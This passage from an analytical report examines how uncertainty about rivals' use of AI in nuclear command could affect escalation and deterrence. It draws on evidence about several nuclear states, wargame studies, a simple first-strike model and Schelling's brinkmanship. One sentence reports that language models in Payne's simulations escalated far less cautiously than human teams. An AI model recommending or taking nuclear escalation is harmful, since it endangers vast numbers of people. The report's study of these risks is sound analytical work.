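Outsiders have tried to infer the rest from Russia's motives. McDonnell and colleagues report that the General Staff feared that improvements in American forces would make Russia's second-strike capability more vulnerable. Such fears would give Russia a reason to seek faster warning and decision support. In December 2021 the chief of the General Staff, Valery Gerasimov, said that strategic stability talks with Washington should cover AI, among other things. The analyst Samuel Bendett concluded in 2024 that Russia's military was pursuing AI for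 several nuclear-related tasks, from surveillance to assessing strike damage.

Russian military authors have also shown signs of caution, writing about exaggerated claims for AI, design errors and the danger that an enemy could attack through the software. Sanctions and the departure of specialists after the invasion of Ukraine may be another constraint. Saltini notes that they have hurt Russia's commercial AI sector, although the state can still fund the military projects it considers critical.

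Almost all this evidence dates from 2021 to 2024. *Waltzing into uncertainty* appeared in January 2026, but it studies Russian ideas about deterrence and makes no claim about what Russia has installed. Analysts can easily overestimate how recent the evidence in a new publication is.

### China

Public sources show that China is enthusiastic about military AI in general, but they contain very little about its nuclear command. A 2017 government plan called for all kinds of AI to be brought quickly into national defence, and the armed forces expect AI and autonomous weapons to dominate what they call "intelligent warfare". However, McDonnell and colleagues searched Chinese-language sources and found very little authoritative writing on AI in China's own nuclear operations, and no confirmed use that would show how its nuclear command works today.

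Official plans have not filled this gap in outsiders' knowledge. Chinese officials have stressed the importance of better strategic early warning and of AI in military command, but China's Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 does not mention military uses, according to RSIS. The joint statement by Biden and Xi in November 2024 addressed who should decide on nuclear use, but not what AI might do before that decision.

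Chinese specialists outside government are more forthcoming. Saltini found them interested in AI for early warning, surveillance and decision support, but worried about corrupted data and shorter decision times. Some thought the technology too immature to support nuclear decisions. An informal consensus among scholars, policy experts and some officers held that humans should have the final say.

McDonnell and colleagues inferred that China would probably at least consider a wide range of nuclear uses for AI, because its leaders are enthusiastic about AI, keep tight control over their nuclear forces and are determined not to fall behind the United States. The desire for tight control is an ambiguous reason, since leaders who want it might welcome software that gives them a clearer picture and faster links to their missile crews, or might distrust anything that came between them and their weapons.

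Outsiders are also unsure how heavily China would rely on early-warning software, because they are unsure of its doctrine. China has long promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and analysts have assumed that it stores warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. A force like that has time to check a warning. But some governments and analysts suspect that China is moving towards launching on warning, which would make the software far more important.

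### The other six nuclear-armed states

Britain's government has promised to keep nuclear weapons under human political control, but as of 2023 it had published little or nothing on AI's role in its nuclear strategy. Saltini infers that AI could help with decision support, early warning and communication with submarines. Because Britain always keeps at least one missile submarine on patrol, it has less need than some states to decide within minutes, but outsiders can't tell from this what its planners have chosen.

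French officials also insist on a human role in nuclear decisions. Saltini attributes their near-silence on nuclear AI partly to a belief that the technology is immature and partly to a conservative tradition in French debate on deterrence. France's measures to make its armed forces resilient include continuing operations without AI in extreme situations, which is rare evidence about how far a state relies on AI. But this is an aim for the armed forces as a whole and doesn't show that the nuclear forces have practised operating without AI.

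Outside judgement of India is more definite. In *Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Systems and Escalation Risks*, Patil and Rawat (2025) see no prospect of automation in India's NC3 in the short to medium term. They cite political and military priorities, limited resources and an early-stage defence AI sector. Both work at an Indian think tank, and Patil previously worked in the secretariat of India's National Security Council, so they are well placed to judge, but their assessment is not a statement of government policy. They also point out that India is combining precision weapons, satellite tracking and airborne sensors in ways that mix its nuclear and non-nuclear capabilities. AI could therefore affect nuclear decisions indirectly even if India automated nothing in NC3 itself.

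The evidence on Pakistan, Israel and North Korea is much poorer. McDonnell and colleagues chose to focus on the three largest competitors, and Saltini covered only the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

For Pakistan, the main argument is Horowitz's inference that a state with a smaller, less secure arsenal may be more tempted by automation. This suggests a possible motive but is not evidence that Pakistan has acted on it. Israel neither confirms nor denies that it has nuclear weapons, so it publishes no nuclear doctrine. Its army reportedly relied on the AI targeting system Lavender for conventional bombing in Gaza, but this does not show that its nuclear forces rely on AI in the same way.

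North Korea's September 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for an automatic and immediate nuclear strike if an enemy attack endangers the command system. "Automatic" could mean that a machine would launch the weapons or that officers have standing orders to do so. North Korea may also be exaggerating to deter an attack on Kim Jong Un. The law is a stated plan and does not show whether any AI system exists.

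### How analysts fill the gaps

When they lack evidence, analysts may assume that a rival thinks as they do, a habit known as mirror-imaging. Zatsepina argues that this is especially risky with Russia because Russian and Western officials mean different things by deterrence. In the Western sense, a state deters an attack by threatening to respond. The Russian term, *strategicheskoe sderzhivanie*, is closer to "strategic restraining" and covers military and non-military measures in peace and war, including active steps to limit an opponent before it attacks.

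Western analysts have misjudged Russian nuclear planning in this way before. Some believed Russia meant to exploit its larger stock of low-yield nuclear weapons by launching a small strike that would force the United States to choose between an excessive response and none. Michael Kofman and Anya Fink, whom Zatsepina cites, found no such reasoning in Russian military doctrine. They thought Russian planners were instead counting on the United States having less at stake in a distant regional war.

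The same habit could lead analysts to misread Russian software. Suppose a leaked document showed a Russian decision-support system recommending threatening moves early in a crisis. An American analyst who assumed such systems were meant to give leaders more time might conclude that the system was faulty, or that Russia had decided on war. But the system's designers might have intended those moves to keep the crisis from growing.

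The contrast between the two traditions has limits. According to McDonnell and colleagues, early American automation was meant to help the United States either retaliate or strike first if an attack was imminent. American practice was therefore not purely about threatening to respond, as the Western definition suggests. Differences in doctrine also do not necessarily carry over into software, especially when engineers in both countries face the same missile flight times.

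Mirror-imaging can be hard to detect even in careful work. The goals that McDonnell and colleagues consider most likely for Russia are much like those they list for the United States, including more time to decide, better missile defence and more effective strikes. The two countries' goals may really be similar, because each fears a fast attack by the other. But the lists would also look similar if American analysts had unconsciously modelled Russia's goals on those of their own country.

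Governments can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a rival is more reckless than they are. Britain's Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy predicted that adversaries would use technology in ways that Britain "would consider unethical and unsafe". According to Saltini, French officials worry less about AI itself than about other nuclear powers relying on it too much. Either concern may be justified, but neither government has published enough about foreign nuclear systems to show this.

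Official publicity is also a poor substitute for evidence. In 2021 Russia's deputy defence minister, Ruslan Tsalikov, said the country already had the potential to lead the world in AI, while Bendett's research found that Russia feared falling behind the United States and China. These are compatible, since a government that thinks it is falling behind has a reason to look stronger. Russian strategists also study "reflexive control", which means influencing an opponent's decisions by shaping the information it receives. An analyst who treats official claims about AI as a measure of capability may be drawing the conclusion that officials intended.

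A state's silence about AI in nuclear command is no easier to interpret. RSIS asks whether American and Chinese policies omit the subject because officials have neglected it or because they want to keep rivals guessing. In France, officials may also be silent because they think the technology is too immature to discuss or because they dislike debating nuclear deterrence in public. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine explicitly aims to keep an adversary in "uncertainty regarding the scale, time and place" of retaliation, but that does not show that Russia is being deliberately ambiguous about AI.

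Repetition can make all these guesses look better established than they are. Patil and Rawat write that most nuclear-armed states have begun integrating AI into NC3, but they acknowledge that details are sparse and that conventional weapons and research programmes offer only a glimpse of military thinking. They cite Saltini elsewhere in their paper, and Zatsepina draws on both Saltini and McDonnell and colleagues. Because some of these works draw on others, agreement among all four should not count as four independent pieces of evidence.

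Much of the apparent agreement also depends on how broad the word "AI" is. Participants at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting in February 2026 took for granted that AI was already in parts of NC3, but they might have meant anything from decades-old signal processing to a modern image classifier. A rival that accepted the general statement would still not know which kind of system it faced.

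### What intelligence services may know

Intelligence services almost certainly know more than is public. They can intercept communications, recruit officials and break into the networks of companies that build military software. Their findings may stay secret for decades, as the White House's review of the VRYAN computer model did. The lack of public evidence in 2026 about Chinese warning software therefore doesn't mean that Washington knows little about it.

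Nobody outside the intelligence services can say how much more they know than the public does, but Cold War history suggests that the difference is not always large. American intelligence learned of VRYAN years late. Its analysts tracked a Perimeter test in 1984 with better sensors than the public had, but the test looked ordinary to them.

Espionage probably reveals most about what machines may decide, because a state that delegates launch authority usually has to write down the conditions in orders, regulations or code, which a spy can steal. It can also reveal how the system works, if the spy obtains the program and its test results. How far the force relies on AI is harder to find out. An intelligence service might intercept officers complaining about their software or discussing an exercise in which it failed, and so learn something that no public source contains. But the officers themselves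 may not know how far they would trust the software during a real attack.

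## Whether the uncertainty makes nuclear war more likely

Even a government with good spies may therefore enter a crisis without knowing how far its rival's officers trust their software, or what the software may do by itself. Many analysts fear that this ignorance could help to start a nuclear war. Their argument depends on four claims:

1. A state cannot tell how automated its rival's nuclear forces are.
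2. Because it cannot tell, it plans for a bad case.
3. Planning for a bad case changes how it deploys its forces or behaves in a crisis.
4. The change makes nuclear use more likely.

"Automated" here means that the rival relies heavily on AI, has given machines authority to act, or both. The argument fails if any of the four claims is false. If each claim had a 70% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true would be only about 24%. A 24% chance that the risk of nuclear war is rising would still be a good reason to worry.

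### Reasons to believe and doubt each claim

Public evidence strongly supports the claim that outsiders know little about how rivals use AI in their nuclear forces. They cannot even establish whether Russian or Chinese warning centres use machine learning. But a government can know some limits on what a rival's software can do without understanding how the software works. For example, if the rival stores its warheads apart from its missiles, a false alarm cannot lead to a nuclear launch within minutes, whatever caused it.

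Military staffs tend to plan for a bad case because underestimating an enemy usually seems more dangerous than overestimating one. But leaders can imagine several bad cases, which call for different plans. If they mainly fear that the rival's software will mistake an exercise for an attack, they will cancel the exercise. If they mainly fear that its machines will retaliate even after its leaders are dead, they will avoid striking first. If they fear that its AI can find their missiles, they may prepare to fire them early. Only this last plan clearly fits the argument that uncertainty makes nuclear war more likely.

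Scholars have disagreed for decades about how states respond to uncertainty over new military technology (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023). Some think the uncertainty frightens states into striking first or adopting risky launch procedures, while others think it makes them cautious. A third group thinks false certainty is more dangerous, when leaders believe a new capability works better than it does.

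A frightened state can put more weapons on alert, authorize commanders to launch without the leader, automate part of its response or prepare to launch on warning. Fear of a surprise attack on the leadership led the Soviet Union to build Perimeter. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz gives a reason to expect smaller changes in posture. Nuclear war plans already allow for conventional defeat and very little time to decide, so fast AI-enabled warfare would not be an entirely new problem for planners. He acknowledges that this is less reassuring when nuclear and conventional forces share command networks.

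Some of these changes, such as higher alert levels and predelegation, would make a mistaken launch more likely. Fear could also lead to a deliberate launch. Schneider and colleagues recall that Ashton Carter, later US defense secretary, warned in 1987 that superpowers could become so afraid for their command systems that they would seriously consider striking first.

Yet a state that feared its rival's software could also keep its bombers farther from the border, or protect its missiles so that it did not need to fire them quickly. Some pessimists about AI accept that uncertainty can encourage caution. Johnson argues in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* that relying on AI for strategic decisions would be destabilizing, partly because misplaced confidence in machines could remove the doubt that makes military planners careful.

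### When would striking first pay?

A simple model, using only invented numbers, shows how uncertainty about automation could tempt a government to strike first, and how many other conditions would also have to hold.

Let p be the probability, in the government's view, that its rival is automated. Suppose that an automated rival has a 10% chance of launching a nuclear attack during the crisis, and that a rival without automation has a 1% chance. Then:

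chance of attack = 0.10 × p + 0.01 × (1 − p)

If the government has no idea whether its rival is automated and sets p at 0.5, the chance of attack is 5.5%.

The government can wait or strike first. If it waits, it risks suffering the rival's full attack. If it strikes first, it will certainly suffer retaliation, but only from the weapons that survive. Striking first reduces the expected damage only if:

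chance of attack > damage suffered after striking first ÷ damage suffered after being struck

Suppose that a full attack would kill 100 million of the government's people and that retaliation by the surviving weapons would kill 5 million, a damage ratio of 0.05. Waiting leads to 5.5 million expected deaths and striking first leads to 5 million, so a strike is the better choice in the model. At this ratio, that is true whenever p is above about 0.44. The table gives the threshold for other ratios.

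| Damage ratio | How sure the government must be that its rival is automated before striking first pays |
|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | Striking first pays at any value of p |
| 0.02 | p above 0.11 |
| 0.05 | p above 0.44 |
| 0.08 | p above 0.78 |
| 0.10 or higher | Striking first never pays |

When the rival has a secure second strike, the ratio is close to 1, because the attacker suffers almost as much as it would have suffered by being struck. Striking first then makes no sense at any value of p. The same is true at any ratio of 0.10 or above, since even a rival known to be automated has only a 10% chance of attacking. With these numbers, uncertainty about automation can affect the decision only if a first strike would prevent more than 90% of the damage. The United States and Russia could hardly expect that from a strike on each other, but a large nuclear power might hope for it against a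 small arsenal. This fits Horowitz's view that second-strike capability matters most.

AI could also change the damage ratio by helping a state track mobile missile launchers and submarines, since a first strike might then destroy more of them. Horowitz doubts this will be easy. An attacker would have to track all the launchers at once across a large country, send their positions to its weapons and hit them before they moved. Following submarines with undersea sensors would require advances in batteries and miniature electronics as well as in AI. But leaders would act on their own estimate of the ratio, which could be far too low if they overrated their surveillance.

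Even in this model, uncertainty can make a strike either more or less likely, so better intelligence could prevent a war or start one. At a ratio of 0.05, a government that sets p at 0.5 strikes. If it could discover the truth, it would have an even chance of learning that its rival was not automated, in which case it would wait. At a ratio of 0.08, the same government waits, because 5.5% is less than 8%, but it would strike if it learned that its rival was automated.

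The model treats the certain death of 5 million people as better than a 5.5% chance that 100 million die. A real leader might prefer to wait, since waiting brings a 94.5% chance that nobody dies. The model also leaves out the people a first strike would kill in the other country and the strike's effects on the climate and on other states.

The chance of attack is fixed in the model, but in a crisis it would depend on what both sides did. A government could lower it by pulling back its forces, or raise it by preparing a first strike that its rival noticed. The rival might be making the same calculation, so each side's fear could increase the other's.

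The model also assumes that automation affects only the chance of attack. But a rival with a system like Perimeter would also be more likely to retaliate after a strike on its leaders. Suppose the damage ratio is 0.05 against an ordinary rival and 0.5 against an automated one. When p is 0.5, the average ratio is 0.275, five times the chance of attack, and striking first is never the better choice at any value of p. This is why some strategists think uncertainty about automation could deter a first strike.

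Finally, the model covers only a deliberate first strike, and not a war that begins through inadvertent or accidental escalation.

### Decision, malfunction or machine response

Suppose that during a crisis one state's drone fires on another's patrol ship. A leader may have ordered the attack, the drone's software may have failed, or the software may have worked as its designers intended, responding to something the ship did without anyone deciding to attack that day. Erskine and Miller (2026) warn in *Computer says, “war”* that autonomous aircraft or submarines could start a conflict through this kind of unintended escalation, and that automated replies to cyberattacks could do the same.

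The ship's government needs to know which explanation is right because each calls for a different response. It can threaten or bargain with a leader who ordered the attack. If the software failed, the government would do better to telephone and wait. If the drone was following a rule, the government needs to learn the rule so its other ships can avoid triggering it.

This problem existed before AI. Johnson mentions a test of an intercontinental missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California at the height of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Soviet observers could have taken the test for a threat. Automation adds ways for forces to act without a leader's decision, and it leaves fewer people who can explain afterwards what happened.

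The possibility of malfunction also makes deliberate signals less informative. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance that its rival is preparing to attack. Leaders who are preparing an attack would move their missile launchers out of their bases 80% of the time, and leaders who are not would do so 5% of the time. If only leaders can order the move, seeing it should raise the estimated chance of an attack from 10% to 64%. But if software also sends the launchers out in 20% of crises, whatever the leaders intend, seeing the move should raise the estimate only to 28%.

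The lower estimate is useful if the launchers moved by mistake, because it makes the government less likely to overreact. It can also let a president who does not want a war call the drone attack an accident without seeming weak. But the lower estimate is dangerous if the rival moved its launchers as a final warning.

The uncertainty also makes it harder for a leader to reassure an adversary. A leader whose launchers moved by mistake would blame the software, but so would a leader stalling before an attack. The more often such faults happen, the more believable the lie becomes. Bringing the launchers back would be more convincing than a telephone call, but the other side might still wonder whether the software would send them out again. A leader who did not understand the fault could not honestly promise that this wouldn't happen.

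Machines may also have to interpret attempts at reassurance. Johnson thinks they would probably be worse than people at recognizing that an enemy wants to de-escalate. A state might show it is willing to fight while trying to avoid war, for example by sending ships towards a disputed island but stopping them short of it. A program might register only the approaching ships. The program might also recommend or take actions that sent a message its commanders had not intended.

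### Games with human and machine decision-makers

Nobody can observe a nuclear crisis between AI-enabled forces, so researchers have used wargames to study how people might behave in one. RAND, a US research organization, published an early example in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. Wong described the scenario in a RAND interview, *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). The United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against China, the dominant power in its region, and all four had AI and autonomous systems.

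The players gave their systems different levels of autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. The speed of the systems then led to inadvertent escalation. Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether the machines might destroy only one another, without anyone caring much. The conflict escalated until people died, and Wong recalled that the game was different after that.

The game was exploratory and dealt with conventional conflict, so it does not show how often fast machines would cause escalation or whether that escalation would become nuclear. It also had no comparison game without autonomous systems. RAND's conclusion that machines will probably understand human signals poorly, especially signals of de-escalation, is a judgement about future systems. The researchers did see players use autonomy settings as signals, but outside a game a rival might not be able to see the setting and might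 notice only that the machines had begun to react faster.

A later game, described in the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024), simulated a crisis over Taiwan. A team playing China faced two versions of the US National Security Council, one run by people and one by AI. The team backed down against the human council, but against the AI council it decided to attack Kinmen and Matsu, two groups of islands that Taiwan holds near the Chinese coast, to prepare for an invasion of Taiwan.

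The institute suggests that the China team became bolder because the AI council had signalled a policy of minimizing confrontation, while the human council had seemed readier to use force. If so, the danger arose because the AI seemed reluctant to use force, rather than because it seemed likely to launch by mistake. But other factors may have shaped the decision, and the AI council sometimes left questions unanswered or answered them only in part. One comparison cannot show whether the China team was reacting to the AI itself or to the particular policy the AI followed.

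### Players who did not know how their rival used AI

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, came closest to testing the argument directly. In early 2023 it ran two tabletop exercises with 29 players, each with at least ten years' experience in national security, and reported the results in *Algorithmic Stability*.

The players advised Green State, whose ally was in a territorial dispute with Purple State. Green and Purple both had nuclear weapons and a second-strike capability. The researchers randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same account of the crisis and the military balance. One group also received an intelligence estimate of Purple's AI capabilities. The other knew that Purple had AI but not how Purple used it in making decisions.

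Over three rounds, Purple moved from threats to limited strikes on the ally and then to widespread conventional attacks, including strikes on Green's early-warning radars and intelligence satellites. The players did not know that the researchers had fixed Purple's moves in advance. In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24 diplomatic, informational, military and economic options. In later rounds, they chose military responses and estimated the risk of nuclear escalation on a six-point scale.

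Not knowing about Purple's AI made no statistically significant difference to the overall strength of players' first responses, but it may have changed the mix of options they chose. Players who knew about the AI chose the mildest options ten times, compared with four times for those who did not. Middling options made up 60% of the uninformed group's choices and 36% of the informed group's. CSIS interprets this as the uninformed players probing a rival they did not understand.

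A significant difference between the groups appeared in the third round. Informed players preferred limited strikes that left Purple a way out, while uninformed players chose a stronger conventional response and argued that escalating sharply might end the fighting sooner. But the two groups' estimates of nuclear risk did not differ significantly, and in the third-round discussions the informed players expressed more concern about a limited nuclear strike.

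These results give some support to the claim that ignorance changes behaviour, at least once a war has begun. They do not show that the change makes nuclear use more likely. A stronger conventional attack could make it more likely, particularly if the attack hit weapons that could carry nuclear warheads. But the players' choices could not provoke Purple, because its moves were fixed.

The finding about conventional escalation also needs to be replicated. With only 29 players, a few unusually aggressive people in one group could have had a large effect. The players discussed the crisis within their groups, so one persuasive person could have influenced several answers. The researchers also made many comparisons, which increases the chance that at least one would look significant by luck. CSIS calls for more observations and more players from outside the United States.

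Some players gave another reason to doubt the bleakest predictions. They worried that Purple's warning software would mistake extra surveillance flights for preparations for war, but thought this unlikely if the system was trained on past events, because the data would include many such flights and very few wars. This is reasonable, but it depends on how the designers trained the system and at what probability they set it to raise an alarm.

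### Teams with vulnerable command systems

Schneider and colleagues ran a much larger set of games, with 580 players in 115 teams. The games were about cyberattacks rather than AI, but they addressed the same dispute over whether uncertainty about nuclear command frightens leaders into escalating or makes them careful.

Teams of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using nuclear weapons first. Each team wrote a plan for each scenario, and its members then answered a survey about their reasons.

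The researchers varied two facts at random. Some teams learned that the enemy could probably break into their nuclear command system and stop them from launching. Some learned that they could probably do this to the enemy. In both cases, the effect would last for an unknown time. Some teams had both the weakness and the means of attack, some had one, and some had neither.

| What the team had | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first scenario | Used nuclear weapons in the second scenario |
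|---|---|---|
| Only the means of attack | 41% | 21% |
| The means of attack and the weakness | 38% | 11% |
| Only the weakness | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario, and only 9% did in the second. None of the teams with only the weakness used them, although those teams should have used them most if uncertainty about their own command system had frightened teams into striking first. They were also the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second scenario, while almost 90% of the teams with the means of attack went on alert. Among players with only the weakness, 60% in the first scenario and 48% in the second said it had made them more restrained. Some doubted that their weapons would work.

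The means of attack had the opposite effect. In the second scenario, 82% of teams that had only the means of attack used it, as did 92% of those that also had the weakness. A little over 30% of the teams without it wrote one into their plans anyway. Forty-three teams described counterforce campaigns, and all but four of these included a cyberattack on the enemy's command system. Schneider and colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear, because players tended to trust their own cyberweapon more than they feared the enemy's, even though the descriptions of the means of attack and the weakness had almost identical wording.

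Many teams also responded to vulnerability by delegating launch authority to lower commanders or automating it. One team planned to let commanders retaliate after either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and to tell the enemy so. Another wanted to announce that every nuclear site could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. These teams were trying to make retaliation certain, but their plans would also have made it harder to prevent a launch by mistake.

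The game had no live opponent, and the researchers did not simulate the consequences of the teams' plans, so it shows that some people would accept the danger of delegation but not how often delegation would lead to an accidental launch. The rates of nuclear use also come from small groups. If the four groups were about the same size, the difference between 21% and 11% is only about three teams.

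About 71% of the players were American, and only 16% described themselves as having nuclear expertise. The cyberweapon was a deliberate worst case. Schneider and colleagues note that such a powerful one is unlikely to exist unless a state has built a highly centralized command system with few backups.

The results do not apply directly to AI, because the teams were unsure about their own command system, not the enemy's automation. The closest parallel to the teams with a cyberweapon would be a government that believed it had found a flaw in its rival's warning software. It might expect to blind the rival and destroy its missiles before anyone could respond. The next software update might remove the flaw, which would add pressure to use it soon. Schneider and colleagues cite Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay on a similar problem with cyberweapons, which are useful only briefly and can tempt a state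 to act while they still work.

How a state arranges its command network would affect the temptation. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* deals with a single weakness, while *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* considers the structure of the whole network. It argues that highly centralized command or data-processing hubs are efficient but can create incentives for deliberate nuclear escalation. Complexity, and links between nuclear and conventional systems, make inadvertent escalation more likely. An AI system that combined all of a state's warning data could become such a hub. A rival might be less cautious if it felt sure of the hub's location and weaknesses than if it only suspected that the hub existed.

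The human teams were far more restrained than the language models in Payne's simulations, though the rules and scenarios differed. Payne's models also faced each other, so their behaviour cannot show how human leaders respond when they are unsure about a rival's AI. An article in War on the Rocks similarly argues that such games reveal little about nuclear conflict under human control.

### What the 2025 workshops added

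In 2025 two research organizations used hypothetical scenarios, rather than controlled experiments, to ask specialists how AI might affect nuclear escalation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025) describes four scenarios, which differ in how much AI is used in nuclear command and how strong the international rules are. More than 60 senior officials, technical experts and members of civil society discussed them in Washington that April.

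In the two more stable futures, states either use a lot of AI under strict common rules or keep it out of the most sensitive tasks. The third is an arms race without rules, in which governments deliberately keep rivals uncertain about AI and "no one fully understands how war might begin". In the fourth, the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea automate quickly. The cautious states must then decide whether to copy rivals they consider reckless.

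The organizers wrote these outcomes into the scenarios, and in them the rules and the rivals seem to matter as much as the amount of AI. The Institute for Security and Technology also asked participants not to "fight the scenario". Even if participants agreed that the arms race looked dangerous, their agreement would not test whether uncertainty causes war. The published exercise includes the scenarios and questions but not the participants' answers.

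SIPRI held a similar workshop in Stockholm in September, with experts from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states. They used three scenarios to discuss whether military AI creates new risks of escalation or worsens old ones. In its announcement, SIPRI gave no conclusions but said the discussions would contribute to a later publication, so neither workshop's published account adds a finding to the evidence from the wargames. Even a clear consensus would have been expert opinion, which can help identify dangers but does not measure how people behave when they face them.

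The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* calls for more experimental wargames for this reason, and notes that the Washington exercise was not specifically experimental. A better test of the four claims would vary what each team knew about its rival's automation and let teams raise alert levels or delegate launch authority. It would also need a live opponent. CSIS fixed the rival's moves in advance, and Schneider and colleagues had no opposing team, so neither could observe whether one side's precautions might frighten the other into taking more dangerous ones.

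## Whether uncertainty about automation can deter

One team in the cyberattack wargames wanted to announce that its nuclear sites could launch by themselves. An enemy that believed this would expect retaliation that a frightened president could not call off. The economist Schelling (1960) explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* why giving up control in this way can make a threat more effective.

### Chicken and the threat that leaves something to chance

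A government that threatens nuclear war against another nuclear-armed state is hard to believe, because carrying out the threat would probably bring about its own destruction. Strategists compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that winning is worth 1 point, losing costs 1, a crash costs each driver 100, and nobody gains or loses if both swerve. If r is the probability that the other driver will go straight on, then:

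expected result of going straight = (1 − r) × 1 − r × 100

expected result of swerving = −r × 1

Swerving is the better choice whenever r is above 1%. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window raises r to almost 100%, so the other driver should swerve. The trick doesn't work if the other driver doesn't see it, and both drivers die if both try it.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Delegating Destruction* that an automated launch system is the closest a nuclear-armed state can come to throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken. If a leader makes a public threat, puts missiles on high alert or delegates authority to officers, someone must still decide to launch. A computer will carry out a suicidal threat unless its designers have programmed it not to.

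Schelling thought a state could also win such a contest without making war certain. If a man in a rowing boat threatens to drown himself and his companion unless the companion rows, he won't be believed, but if he starts rocking the boat, the companion may well row. Schelling called this a threat that leaves something to chance, and defined brinkmanship as "the deliberate creation of a recognizable risk of war". He pictured the brink as a slope that gets steeper, where a person may slip while trying not to, rather than a cliff edge from which someone decides to jump.

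In Schelling's view, keeping an enemy guessing deters it only when the outcome depends partly on events that neither side fully controls. A government that says it may retaliate, but keeps the choice to itself, admits that it may not. The enemy will probably guess that the government would prefer not to retaliate when the time comes.

His purest example was an imaginary black box containing a roulette wheel. Its owner tells the Soviet Union that the wheel will spin once a day, that a certain result will start a total war, and that nobody can stop the box until Moscow meets the owner's demands. The owner also states the odds and demonstrates how the box works. The odds have to be low because the danger begins at once and both sides share it. At 1% a week, a figure Schelling used elsewhere in the chapter, the chance of war would reach about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year.

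A state can pose such a threat without meaning to. Schelling pointed out that crises put forces on alert and make false alarms more dangerous, so a government that provokes a crisis increases its own risk of an accidental war. Warning software that nobody fully understands could have the same effect today. But Schelling noted that a threat of massive destruction works only if it comes with an implied promise of safety for an enemy that complies. Software that might misfire even if the enemy complies weakens that promise.

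### Known, suspected and secret machines

The effect of an automatic response on a rival depends on whether the rival knows about it, suspects it or is unaware of it.

An automatic response that a rival knows about works like the discarded steering wheel if the rival also knows what would trigger it. A rival that knows the machine exists but not what triggers it may set off a launch by accident.

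A secret automatic response cannot deter a rival, because it does not change what the rival expects. It could still retaliate or launch by mistake. The plot of the film *Dr. Strangelove* depends on such secrecy, as the Americans learn of the Soviet doomsday machine only when their bombers are already on the way. The real Soviet system, Perimeter, had much the same flaw while the Americans did not know about it.

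Since 1993, when Blair described Perimeter publicly, outsiders have known enough to suspect an automatic response but not to be sure of one. Judging by the numbers from the game of chicken, that suspicion might be enough to deter. Suppose a rival thinks a human leader would carry out a nuclear threat 0.5% of the time and a machine 90% of the time. Its estimate of the danger passes the 1% threshold once it thinks there is a 0.6% chance that the machine exists.

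If real governments reasoned like this, almost any nuclear threat would succeed. Yet in 1999 Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, apparently hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the change, and India fought back. Governments may ignore very small risks, or care much more about what is at stake than assumed here. If the threshold were 20% instead of 1%, the rival would have to believe there was at least a 22% chance that the machine existed to be deterred.

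A suspected machine also differs from the rocking boat because only its owner knows whether it exists, whereas both people in the boat can feel it move. The rival may be tempted to find out with a small provocation, which would be fairly safe if the machine did not exist and possibly fatal if it did.

### Why a boast may not be believed

A government could try to remove the doubt by announcing that it has automated its nuclear response. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, give three reasons a rival might not believe it. Political leaders dislike giving up control of important decisions. They are also very unlikely to prove their claim by sharing the source code, since an enemy could search it for weaknesses. And if the claim brings an advantage, leaders have a reason to make it falsely, because they would avoid the dangers of a real system.

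How much an announcement reveals depends on how many governments would bluff. Suppose a rival sees a 10% chance that a government has automated its launch system, and assumes that any government with such a system would announce it. The announcement should raise the rival's estimate to only 18% if half of the governments without such a system would bluff, but to 69% if just 5% of them would.

Recent progress in AI makes a leader's claim to have automated nuclear forces technically plausible. Schwartz and Horowitz think a rival might also believe the claim if it came from a leader who is losing a war and has little left to lose, or from an autocrat known to distrust the army. Announcing it publicly can make it more believable, because a leader caught lying would lose reputation and find later threats harder to make. Spies and intercepted messages might show whether the claim is true.

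A demonstration would help less than Schelling's example suggests. Observers would be unable to tell whether a person or a machine had started the launch, as with Perimeter's test in 1984. The owner could also put a person back in charge the day after a successful test.

Another difficulty is that real leaders would almost certainly want an off switch, which Schelling's black box lacks. A rival that knew about the switch might hold out and wait for them to use it, so the threat would again depend on the leaders' nerve. Schelling himself wrote that someone who starts a risky action but can still stop it does not necessarily win, because the opponent may stand firm in the hope that he will stop.

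Governments might therefore prefer to hint at automation. Schwartz and Horowitz compare this to the deliberate vagueness of American policy on defending Taiwan. A hint creates some doubt for the rival and does less damage to the leader's reputation if nothing happens. But it also gives the rival less reason to believe that the leader has given up control.

### Automated threats in an imaginary invasion of Estonia

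Schwartz and Horowitz tested how the British public and Members of Parliament (MPs) respond to automated threats. In their scenario, set in 2030, the war in Ukraine ended in 2025, Vladimir Putin still leads Russia, and Russian forces have invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin publicly threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces in Estonia.

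Members of the public read one of two main versions. In one, Putin would make the final decision. In the other, he announced that Russia's AI systems would launch a weapon automatically if early warning detected a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft, so that a computer would make the final decision. Both versions said British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order, and the automated version added that they had confirmed the launch system was on.

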